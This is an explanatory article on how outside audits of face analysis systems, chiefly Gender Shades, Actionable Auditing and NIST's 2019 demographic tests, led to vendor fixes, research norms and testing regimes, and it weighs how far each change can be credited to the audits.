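# How activist and artistic audits of AI systems become institutional accountability standards

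## What outside audits are, and what it means for one to become a standard

An outside audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an examination by people the system's owner neither invited nor paid. Since about 2016, academic researchers, artists, journalists and campaigners have audited face analysis software, hiring tools, collections of training images and online platforms in this way. After some of these audits, companies changed their products, research groups withdrew datasets, and governments set up tests or passed laws. Owners disputed or blocked other audits, and many had no recorded effect.

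Two works by Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, show how different such audits can be. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' programs for telling a person's sex from a photograph. Their error rates were no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. "AI, Ain't I a Woman?" is a poem that Buolamwini speaks over screen recordings of commercial systems processing pictures of famous Black women. Google's system returns the label "gentleman" for Sojourner Truth, who escaped slavery and campaigned for its abolition. Another system finds no face in a picture of the young Oprah Winfrey.

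Buolamwini's doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (2022), pairs the existing term "algorithmic audit" with a new one, "evocative audit". An algorithmic audit measures how often a system fails, and for whom. She considered such audits necessary but incomplete, because a failure rate doesn't show how the failure harms people, and publishing one isn't enough to make anyone act. An evocative audit shows that harm. It must include a counter-demo, a demonstration in which the audience watches the product fail. In *AI, Ain't I a Woman?*, Literary Hub's extract from her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, she explains the term by contrasting it with launch events, where companies show off new products with carefully selected examples. She made her own recordings by uploading a photograph to the companies' public demonstration pages and filming the result.

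Buolamwini's thesis supervisor, Zuckerman (2021), wrote in *Hope and Joy* that an evocative audit has "an N of one" and is hard to generalise from. A counter-demo can show that a product on sale fails on a particular face, but not how often it fails, because the person filming picks the photographs, just as the presenter at a product launch picks the examples. Zuckerman still credited an earlier counter-demo with making the measured audit famous. In it, software detected Buolamwini's face only after she put on a white mask. He made this judgement in a congratulatory blog post and did not measure which work persuaded whom. Hemment, Aylett and colleagues (2019) had put forward a similar idea in *Experiential AI*, that art can make the boundaries of AI systems visible where technical explanation falls short, and they also presented it as a hypothesis.

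### What counts as an audit

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic audit studies together with the work of journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They define an audit as an independent assessment that compares an identified target with articulated expectations, with accountability as its purpose. Each term does some work:

- "Independent" means that the auditors are separate from the engineers who built the system, though both may draw a salary from the same company.
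- An "identified target" is a specific product, model or dataset. Where the product is closed, an open component can stand in for it: auditors of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio tested OpenCV, the open-source software underneath it.
- "Articulated expectations" can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the American four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should reach at least 80% of the highest group's.
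- "Accountability" rules out papers that study fairness in the abstract, with no consequence for anyone in view.

This definition doesn't require an audit to measure an error rate. Buolamwini's poem qualifies because it targets commercial systems with known owners, tests the expectation that products for a wide market should work on most people's faces, and aims to make their failures public.

Other writers use the word "audit" more narrowly. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves it for evaluations in which the auditor has formal access to the system and reaches a definite outcome, such as pass or fail. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) credit journalists, academics and non-profit groups with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm, but note that this work is not conventionally considered auditing. The convention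 has a basis, since outsiders often cannot see what data a system holds or how it scores people. But it also makes the owner's cooperation part of the definition, so an owner with something to hide could keep an investigation from counting as an audit by refusing to cooperate.

Who chooses the question, who grants access and who may publish are more useful things to know about an audit than its label.

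| Kind of audit | Who chooses the question | Who grants access | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The company | The company, to its own staff | The company, which seldom publishes |
| Contracted | Company and auditor, by agreement | The company, under the contract | Often the company, through the contract |
| Legally required | A legislature or regulator | The company, under legal obligation | The law sets the terms |
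| Uninvited (an outside audit) | The auditor | Nobody; the auditor uses what is public or what the law lets people request | The auditor |

Contracted audits have caused the most trouble over publication. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, describes two cases involving software that screens job candidates. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product, then put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Its rival pymetrics let the academics it had hired publish their full methods and results at a research conference. Members of the conference's community still protested in an open letter, because pymetrics was advertising a "third-party audit" that it had paid for and its own employees had co-written.

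Making an audit a legal requirement changes what it examines and what access the auditor gets more than it changes who pays. Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly audit of very large platforms, in which the auditor must judge, with reasonable assurance, whether the platform meets all its duties under the Act. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that in Britain the regulator Ofcom can order a report from a "skilled person" or inspect a service itself. Companies that are legally required to undergo an audit often select and pay their own auditor, which is why Birhane and colleagues class the DSA's "independent auditors" as internal.

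An outside auditor, by contrast, is free to ask anything and publish everything, but has little to examine and no protection from retaliation. Sometimes the law gives outside auditors access to data. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) audited the pay of Uber drivers in the UK without Uber's consent. The 258 drivers who took part used their right under data protection law to obtain the records Uber held on them, covering more than 1.5 million trips. The researchers could then analyse data from Uber's internal systems, though still in the categories Uber had chosen for recording it.

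"Third-party audit" has meant different things to different people, and the differences matter for the newest AI systems. *Who Audits the Auditors?* uses the term for an audit by someone with no contractual tie to the target. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for audits by people with deep access to the confidential information of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Companies that now give such access usually negotiate each contract individually, and they can influence the audit's timing, scope and publication. The term is most useful in its broad sense, for any audit by a body separate from the developer and its customers. That includes uninvited audits, called outside audits here, as well as those that are contracted or required by law.

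### Error rates and two kinds of face analysis

Many early outside audits examined software that analyses faces. This software learns from a training dataset, a large collection of example images. Developers then compare systems on a benchmark, a separate collection of images with known correct answers. A system's error rate is the share of answers it gets wrong, and it depends on whose faces the benchmark includes.

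Suppose a company tests a program on 1,000 photographs, 900 of people with lighter skin and 100 of people with darker skin. The program gets 9 of the 900 wrong and 30 of the 100. The overall error rate is the average of the two group rates, weighted by each group's share of the photographs:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

The company can truthfully advertise 96.1% accuracy for a program that fails almost one darker-skinned person in three. On a benchmark with 500 people from each group, the same program would have an error rate of 15.5%. Dividing the groups further may reveal more. If the 100 darker-skinned people are 50 women and 50 men, and 28 of the 30 errors fall on the women, the women's error rate is 56% and the men's is 4%. Further division also leaves fewer people in each group, and in a group of 50, each error moves the rate by two percentage points.

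Buolamwini and Gebru cite a face recognition system whose developers reported 97.35% accuracy on LFW, a set of celebrity photographs that was long the field's main benchmark. By one estimate, the people in LFW were 77.5% male and 83.5% white. The developers didn't break down the results by race or sex, so nobody could tell from the overall figure how well the system worked on women or people who weren't white.

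Face classification and face recognition are different tasks, though they are often confused in public debate. A classifier assigns a single photograph to a category, such as male or female. A recognition system decides whether two photographs show the same person. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares the two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold set by the operator, the system reports a match.

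Face recognition can make two kinds of error. A false positive matches two different people, and a false negative fails to match two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold, the similarity score required for a match, produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. The consequences depend on the use. A false negative may mean that someone has to try twice to unlock their phone, while a false positive in a police or immigration search can lead to a false accusation or detention. Most operators apply one threshold to everybody, so if two strangers from one group tend to score as more alike than two strangers from another, the first group will have more false positives. NIST calls such a gap in error rates between groups a demographic differential.

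Buolamwini and Gebru tested only classification, not recognition. Pangelinan, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, observe that press coverage of the study generally ignored the difference. Grother and colleagues complain that people widely cited studies of classification as evidence against recognition, which those studies had not examined. The 34.7% figure was a good reason to test recognition systems, but it did not measure their errors.

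### What counts as uptake

Uptake means that an institution changes something after an audit and the change lasts. Publicity alone does not qualify. Birhane and colleagues counted press coverage as an impact, which is reasonable because the effects of audits are hard to detect, but coverage does not oblige an institution to change anything. Buolamwini reports that the study and the poem reached more than a million people, but that reach is not evidence that any institution changed.

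Vendor change is the most direct form, in which the company retrains its system, drops a feature or stops selling to certain customers. It affects one company, which can later reverse it. A research norm is a habit that spreads among the people who build and study such systems, such as reporting error rates by subgroup. Only reviewers and colleagues enforce it. Dataset withdrawals belong partly in this category. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a research collection, took it down after an audit, and Microsoft discontinued a dataset of celebrity faces after a *Financial Times* investigation. Withdrawal removes a dataset from its official source but doesn't remove existing copies and derived versions, so the norm has changed only if researchers stop using those too.

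A testing regime is a standing programme in which a public or standards body measures many systems by one published method. One example is NIST's vendor tests, whose 2019 report covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Because developers submit the algorithms themselves, this kind of regime misses companies that choose not to take part. A legal duty can cover those companies too. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of automated hiring tools, and the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits every year (Srba, 2026, *Beyond the Checkbox*).

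An audit has become a standard when its question applies to systems the auditor never examined. A norm, a regime or a duty may achieve that, but one vendor's repair does not. Much of the original question can be lost in the process. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five audit reports on software that American forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. All five could pass as compliant with the relevant standard. The standard's drafters had wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever testing exposed failures, but none of the reports set such a restriction. Critics use the term "audit washing" for the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look accountable.

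### Separating cause from sequence

Many claims about what an audit achieved rest on the fact that something changed after the audit appeared. Four questions help to test these claims. Does an official text, such as a law, an agency report or a company announcement, name the audit? Does the timing fit? Was the change already under way before the audit? What happened to comparable targets that nobody had audited?

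Raji and colleagues write that NIST had failed to measure demographic differences in its regular face recognition tests before 2019 and "the intervention of" the *Gender Shades* audit. The audit came out in February 2018 and NIST's report on these differences in December 2019, so the timing fits. The report cites studies of gender classification among its motives, but also a Georgetown University report on police use of face recognition and several studies of demographic effects in recognition itself. NIST already had the testing programme, and by Buolamwini and Gebru's own account it had published a comparison of gender classifiers in 2015 that showed worse results on women's faces. No one can observe what NIST would have done without the audit. The evidence supports saying that the audit contributed to the 2019 tests, but not that NIST would otherwise have left the subject alone.

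Comparison is easier with companies. *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, retested the vendors from the first audit and added two more, Amazon and Kairos. The previously audited vendors had all narrowed their gaps, while Amazon and Kairos had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% on darker-skinned women. This difference is stronger evidence that the first audit had an effect than the order of events alone. However, the first audit had not measured Amazon or Kairos, so the comparison shows that they were behind in 2018 but not whether they had been improving.

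None of the four questions settles a case alone. A company has reasons not to credit its critics, so an announcement that doesn't mention an audit proves little, and a legislator may cite a famous study in support of a bill that was coming anyway. It is fair to say that an audit "caused" a change if an official text names the audit, no change was already under way, and similar targets did not change. "Contributed" is safer if there is an official acknowledgement but there were also other influences. If only the dates fit, the report can say only that the change came after the audit. The University of Oxford's profile page *Dr Joy Buolamwini* says her research "compelled" three technology companies to halt sales of face recognition to the police. That claim needs evidence of what the companies would have done without the research.

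## Gender Shades and the vendors' response, 2016–2022

The research that the Oxford profile credits with halting police sales began with an art project. In October 2015, in her first year at the MIT Media Lab, Buolamwini proposed a mirror that would lay an animal's face or a quotation over the viewer's reflection. *Aspire Mirror* lists its parts, including a half-silvered mirror, a computer screen, a web camera and a ready-made face-tracking program. The program had trouble following her face. In an essay for a 2019 exhibition at the Barbican Centre in London, reprinted in Google Arts & Culture's *Joy Buolamwini*, she recalls that she put on a white Halloween mask as a last resort, and that the mirror then worked and she "became a lion".

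Joy Buolamwini's Aspire Mirror worked almost instantly for lighter-skinned colleagues, and she used a lighter-skinned volunteer when she had to show it in public. She reused the code in UpBeat Walls, an installation that let people paint a wall by moving their heads, and darker-skinned users had trouble with that installation too. MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* traces her discovery of the problem to UpBeat Walls, but in her own essay she traces it to the earlier mirror project.

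Buolamwini writes that the problem didn't seem urgent until she read a 2016 Georgetown University report on police face recognition. The police could search databases containing more than 117 million American adults, using software that nobody had audited for accuracy. She told the story of the mask in a TED talk that year. Expecting people to check her story, she ran her profile picture from the talk through several companies' programs. Most found no face in it, and the rest labelled her male.

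Her master's thesis and then *Gender Shades* examined that second kind of mistake. Gender classification was easy to score because the programs allowed only two answers. The choice also moved the research away from the failure that had started it, because a classifier makes its mistake after finding a face, and the mirror's software had not found hers at all.

### The design of the 2018 audit

Existing benchmarks contained too few darker-skinned women to measure how often programs misclassified them. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of another benchmark, Adience. Of the 500 people in IJB-A, 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

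Gender Shades built a new benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament, who are public figures and whose photographs governments post under permissive licences. To include enough women, it selected parliaments from the Inter-Parliamentary Union's ranking by gender parity. It used the three highest-ranked African parliaments, those of Rwanda (first in the world), Senegal and South Africa, and three high-ranking parliaments from countries with mostly light-skinned populations, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The resulting Pilot Parliaments Benchmark was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men. Choosing countries at the two ends of the skin-tone range sharpened the contrast but left out every parliament in Asia and the Americas.

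The labels recorded skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and a single category can cover many shades. Three people, including both authors, graded each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge how skin reacts to the sun, and a dermatologist settled the final grades. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, so a one-step grading error changed a face's group only if it confused types III and IV. The annotators assigned gender from names, titles and appearance, using the same two categories as the companies. Gender Shades acknowledged that these categories didn't address transgender identities.

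"Gender Shades" tested gender classifiers from three companies in April and May 2017. It included Microsoft and IBM, which had large market shares and public demonstrations, but not Google, which had no public gender classifier at the time. The third classifier was Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Earlier studies had found that face recognition systems from Asia and from the West each tended to work better on their own populations, and Face++ was included to see whether gender classifiers showed the same pattern. All three companies sold classification through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a photograph and receive a label.

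| Error rate, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for between 61% and 72% of each program's errors. According to MIT News, two of the programs had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% for women with the darkest skin, type VI, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The Face++ results show why Gender Shades divided the faces by sex and skin type together. Face++ got 16.5% of darker faces wrong, but nearly all of those errors were on women, and it did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

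Bad photographs could have produced the same pattern, since the Rwandan and Senegalese portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the others. Gender Shades therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and 91 of the 437 members had lighter skin. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no other mistakes. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of these women and IBM 33.1%. Only about 27 of the South African members were lighter-skinned women, so the zero error rates for that group are rough estimates. Photograph quality is still an unlikely explanation for most of the gap. Skin colour alone may not explain it either, and Gender Shades suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

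### Disclosure and the retest

The auditors gave the companies time to respond before naming them. Their procedure resembled coordinated vulnerability disclosure in computer security, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately, allows a fixed period for repairs and then publishes the flaw even if the manufacturer has not fixed it. On 19 December 2017 the auditors sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed. *The New York Times* reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a research conference two weeks later. She also presented IBM's results for an updated product.

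IBM released its new version 66 days after the private disclosure, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini reran the benchmark on all three. They added Amazon, because news had emerged that police were using its Rekognition service, and Kairos, a small face recognition company that had responded publicly to the first audit. They published *Actionable Auditing* on 24 January 2019.

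| | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
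| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

Error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the named companies, and overall error rates fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points. *Actionable Auditing* gives overall error rates of 8.66% for Amazon and 6.60% for Kairos, the two companies added in 2018. Both were within the range of the named companies' pre-audit rates in 2017, lower than those of IBM and Face++ and a little higher than Microsoft's.

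This is a rough natural experiment, meaning that circumstances, not a researcher, determined which companies received the treatment, which here was being named. The three named companies had the three lowest error rates on darker-skinned women in 2018. There are ten ways to pick three companies out of five, so if naming had made no difference and the auditors had picked at random, the named three would have had a one-in-ten chance of having the lowest rates. The result suggests that naming made a difference, but five companies are too few for a firmer conclusion, and the auditors didn't pick at random. They chose the three named companies largely for their place in the market and Amazon for its police customers.

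The missing 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos are a bigger problem, because either company may already have been improving. Kairos was also an imperfect comparison, since its chief executive had published an article about the first audit. Its 22.5% error rate six months later suggests that knowing about the problem had not been enough to fix it.

IBM's account further weakens the causal claim. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of the company's Watson AI system, told MIT News in February 2018 that IBM had been working on its new model for "roughly eight to nine months", so the work had begun about half a year before the auditors sent IBM the paper. He said the model wasn't specifically a response to the paper, but IBM had set out to address Buolamwini's questions and her benchmark. Unless IBM had heard of Buolamwini's work earlier, the audit did not start the project, though it may well have affected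 how IBM tested the model and when it released it.

Microsoft cited *Gender Shades* when it announced its update in June 2018, and said that it had changed its training data. The timing also fits, and no one has shown that the repair was already under way. Face++ improved the most but is the least documented. Raji and Buolamwini found little public response from the company, although they searched only English-language sources. Its new version came out one day after Microsoft's, which would fit their suggestion that naming several competitors at once puts pressure on each of them, but could also be a coincidence. The audit probably contributed to the changes at Microsoft and IBM. For Face++, the evidence is the timing and the comparison with Amazon and Kairos.

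How much the products improved is also uncertain. Both rounds used the same portraits. The auditors had not released the benchmark, but their paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild it, as IBM did. A company could have tuned its program to official portraits without making it much better on ordinary snapshots. The retest also left out any photograph in which a program found no face, so a program that failed to detect Buolamwini's face, as the mirror had, would not have scored lower for it.

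### Amazon's objections

Amazon replied the day after publication with an AWS post titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. In it, Matt Wood, who ran AI at the company's cloud division, called the paper misleading. His main complaints were that the researchers had tested the wrong task and used the wrong settings.

Rekognition had separate features for classifying and matching faces, and the paper had tested only classification. Wood correctly pointed out that the paper nevertheless described its aim as exposing weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products", wording that invited confusion between the two. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, sided with Amazon in its *Note to Press* (2019), which called the press allegations "more fiction than fact".

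The researchers' supporters answered that the distinction mattered less than Amazon claimed. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) reports that a group including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio defended the study and argued that bias in one system was "cause for concern in the other". According to Biometric Update's summary, Buolamwini herself replied that the police could use gender classification to narrow a search. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), prepared for a House of Representatives committee that May, she cited an investigation by *The Intercept* into similar tools, which IBM had supplied to the New York police and which let officers search video for people by hair colour, facial hair and skin tone.

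These replies show that classification errors can matter in policing, but not how often recognition systems match the wrong people. NIST's tests of recognition systems, published that December, found that error rates differed between demographic groups.

The complaint about settings concerned the confidence score that Rekognition attached to each answer. Wood said that the researchers had not disclosed which threshold they used, and that the results were very different at the recommended level. IBM's figures show how much a threshold can matter. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its rebuilt version of the benchmark, counting only answers with a confidence above 99%. The error rate in the retest, which counted every answer, was 16.97%.

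A high confidence threshold prevents some errors but hides other failures, because the program gives no usable answer for faces that score below it. In the 2017 tests, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A 99% threshold would therefore have thrown out more answers about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned people. A fair report would give both the error rate above the threshold and the share of each group for whom the program gave no usable answer.

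Buolamwini also doubted that customers followed Amazon's advice. According to Biometric Update, she said that a program can give a wrong result with high confidence, and that people who use face analysis often keep the default settings. The same report said that police had admitted to not following the company's recommendations. A sheriff's office later said that it used Rekognition only to generate leads and that officers made the final decisions. Amazon recommended the 99% threshold for police use of face matching, but it offered little protection when police didn't apply it.

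Wood also complained that the researchers had tested an outdated version, since Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. They ran the test in August, so they could not have used the November version, but they could have retested before publishing in January. Buolamwini replied that customers may stay on old versions and asked how many had adopted the new one.

Amazon cited two tests of its own. In one, it classified more than 12,000 photographs of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. In the other, it compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a collection of a million faces and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. Amazon published neither the photographs nor the error rates for each group, and the matching test didn't measure how many true matches the threshold rejected. Wood wrote that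 his team could not reproduce the researchers' results and that the researchers had not accepted its offers to collaborate. The researchers had not shared their photographs with any company either, so neither side could fully check the other's numbers.

"I didn't know their reaction would be quite so hostile," Buolamwini said that spring. In June she repeated the charge of corporate hostility in a second *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), this time for the House science committee, and asked for measures to protect the independence of AI ethics research.

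### What "AI, Ain't I a Woman?" added

In 2018 Buolamwini took the findings beyond academic readers with a poem, *AI, Ain't I a Woman?*, which grew out of *Gender Shades* and targeted some of the same companies. One stanza puns on company and product names. "Amazonians" peek through "Windows", a Microsoft product, at "Deep Blues", a reference to IBM's chess computer. "Faces increment scars" alludes to Face++, since "++" adds one to a number in several programming languages.

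The poem is about Ida B. Wells, Shirley Chisholm, Serena Williams and other women whom much of the audience could recognise, rather than the anonymous members of parliament in the error table. Viewers could therefore see for themselves that a label was wrong. The poem also covers mistakes that the study had not measured, such as a program's error about Michelle Obama's hair. In her May testimony, Buolamwini showed the committee a screen capture in which Microsoft's software had detected Obama's face and captioned her "a young man", as a reminder that commercial systems make mistakes.

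Buolamwini used the same examples in an essay for *Time*, setting the failures on Obama, Williams and Oprah Winfrey beside the error rates from the audits. The Barbican exhibition brought *Gender Shades* to museum visitors, and by the time of her exhibition essay, Buolamwini had counted more than 230 articles about the study in over 35 countries. Because the study and the poem circulated together, nobody can say how much of this attention each one earned.

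The poem ends "No label is worthy of our beauty", an objection to labelling itself that the audit had not made. Better accuracy for the group with the highest error rate would address the audit's findings but not this objection. In a post quoted by the Internet Health Report, Buolamwini wrote that accurate and inaccurate face analysis could both violate civil liberties. Her policy demands would also apply to systems that made no errors. In her May testimony, she asked Congress to stop police forces from adopting face recognition until there were rules for it. With civil liberties groups, she launched the Safe Face Pledge, which asked companies to rule out lethal uses and lawless police use.

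### Police sales and the end of gender classification

IBM's next attempt at a fix strengthened the case against simply improving accuracy. In January 2019 the company released Diversity in Faces, a million images meant to help researchers build fairer systems, and cited *Gender Shades* as a reason. In March, NBC revealed that IBM had taken the pictures from Flickr without asking the photographers or their subjects. *Saving Face* (Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues, 2020) warned that well-meant audits can harm the people they are supposed to protect, especially when the data is as sensitive as a face. An audit that finds too few darker-skinned women in a dataset gives companies a reason to collect more of their faces.

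On 8 June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told US senators that the company was leaving the face recognition business. He said IBM opposed using the technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling and violations of basic rights. Within days, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let the police use its face recognition until the United States had a federal law on the technology.

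The police killing of George Floyd on 25 May had set off protests across the country, and the timing of the three announcements is hard to explain without them. *Gender Shades* was more than two years old and *Actionable Auditing* more than one. Microsoft had responded to the audits by nearly closing its gap and IBM by halving its own, while Amazon had rejected the findings. If the audits had been the immediate cause, companies that had responded so differently would probably not have acted in the same week. The decisions also did not depend on the error rates, since Microsoft restricted its sales even though its error rate on darker-skinned women was only 1.5% in the last test.

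The protests don't fully explain IBM's withdrawal, which had begun before they started. Rivero (2020), in *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program*, found that the company had quietly removed face detection from its public API in September 2019, and IBM told him that it had been scaling back its service to existing clients for months. Rivero traces the withdrawal partly to *Gender Shades*, with the Flickr controversy coming between the two. IBM also had less to lose than Microsoft and Amazon, which, Raji told Rivero, sold their recognition technology to more clients.

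Civil rights groups, members of Congress, employees and shareholders had been putting pressure on Amazon since 2018. A shareholders' letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police cited *Gender Shades*. San Francisco banned city agencies from using the technology in May 2019. When the protests made police technology a national issue, campaigners already had a specific product to object to and published numbers to quote. The audits helped to put face recognition on the list of demands, and the protests made the companies act on it in June 2020. The Oxford profile's word "compelled" therefore overstates the effect of the research alone. Even *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, from the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group Buolamwini founded, places the companies' commitments "in the wake of the murder of George Floyd" and of growing opposition to biometric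 surveillance.

In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification from its face analysis service the following year. Microsoft had repaired this feature in 2018, and it had scored best in the retest. The decision also covered tools that claimed to infer age, emotion, facial hair and make-up, most of which *Gender Shades* had never examined, so Microsoft's reasons went beyond the error rates in the study. The audit had already drawn attention to this kind of product, but its link to the retirement is weaker than its link to the 2018 repair, when Microsoft cited the study by name.

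The figures from 2017 and 2018 are now historical, since IBM has left the facial recognition business and Microsoft has dropped gender classification. The Algorithmic Justice League has stopped distributing the original benchmark because European data protection law now covers many of the portraits. It has instead released the companies' original responses to the 2018 study. Researchers can use these responses to check the audit's arithmetic, but they cannot run the same test on a new product.

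## Government and international testing of face recognition by demographic group, 2019–2026

NIST still tests new face recognition algorithms and publishes their error rates by sex, age and region of birth, whereas nobody can run *Gender Shades* on new products any more. In their December 2019 NIST report, Grother and colleagues noted that *Gender Shades* (2018) and its follow-up, both from MIT, had tested only gender classification, and wrote that they had done their own work "to quantify analogous effects in face recognition algorithms". They also called the MIT studies a "cautionary tale", because results had differed greatly by demographic group and by company.

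NIST was already aware of demographic differences before the audits, however. Researchers had known about the broad effects of age and sex since 2003, and from 2017 NIST had reported demographic differences in one-to-one matching about once a month, using smaller sets of mugshots and visa photographs. These reports contradict the claim by Raji and colleagues that NIST had not measured such differences before 2019. The audits probably contributed to NIST's 2019 study, which was much larger and included the first results by group for database searches.

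### The 2019 tests

NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshot records included each person's race. For the other three collections, NIST used country of birth as a rough proxy for race, so it limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

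Developers chose whether to submit algorithms to the study, and some submitted prototypes. Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++, took part. IBM, Amazon and Kairos do not appear in the list of developers, so the study could not settle Amazon's dispute with the auditors over Rekognition.

The tests covered one-to-one verification, in which software compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph, and one-to-many identification, in which it searches a database for a face. To measure false matches in verification, NIST compared about 442,000 application photographs with a similar number of photographs of other people, which made 195 billion pairs of strangers. Testers had traditionally paired strangers at random, so an old man might be compared with a young woman. NIST found that pairing people of the same sex, age group and country raised the rate of false matches more than tenfold.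 The stricter pairing is more realistic, because someone using a stolen passport would pick one whose owner looked similar.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the application photographs, people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the most false positives and people born in Eastern Europe the fewest. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

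False negatives, or missed matches, followed a different pattern. Black people had the lowest rate in the mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others in the border photographs, which were taken more hastily. Grother and colleagues attributed this contrast to image quality. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology had earlier found that Black Americans had more false positives and fewer false negatives than white Americans. Both would occur if an algorithm gave higher similarity scores to pairs of Black faces, whether or not they showed the same person. In that case, counting only missed matches would make the software appear to favour Black people.

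### Why a fixed threshold matters

Almost every operator sets one threshold for everybody. Grother and colleagues give an example in which one algorithm, at one threshold, compared pairs of strangers of the same sex and country of birth. It wrongly matched 0.0046% of the Polish pairs and 0.24% of the Vietnamese pairs, a rate about 52 times as high. The consequences depend on how many comparisons the operator makes.

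| At the same threshold | People born in Poland | People born in Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 0.000046 | 0.0024 |
| Expected false matches in a million comparisons | 46 | 2,400 |
| Expected false matches when searching 1,000 strangers | 0.046 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least one false match in that search | 4.5% | 91% |

The last row uses the formula 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the false match rate and *N* is the number of strangers in the database. It assumes that the software compares the face with each stranger separately, which some search algorithms do not do, and that all the strangers share the person's sex and country of birth, although real databases are mixed. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) explains that the number of false matches for a group also depends on how many of its members are in the database. A police database that holds a disproportionate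 number of people from a group with a high false match rate therefore produces even more false matches for that group.

The operator could raise the threshold until the Vietnamese rate fell to 0.000046, but the software would then miss more true matches for everybody. A researcher can make the difference disappear on paper by setting a separate threshold for each group so that the false match rates are equal. Grother and colleagues complained that most academic studies did something similar by comparing false negatives at a fixed false positive rate, which hid the larger of the two differences. They asked for both error rates for each group at the threshold an operator would use.

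The gap persists in newer software. In his June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. At the same threshold, the odds of a false match between two strangers were about 1 in 24,000 for men born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 for men born in Ghana. The 2019 example used a different algorithm, so the smaller ratio here does not measure progress.

### "Undetectable" differences

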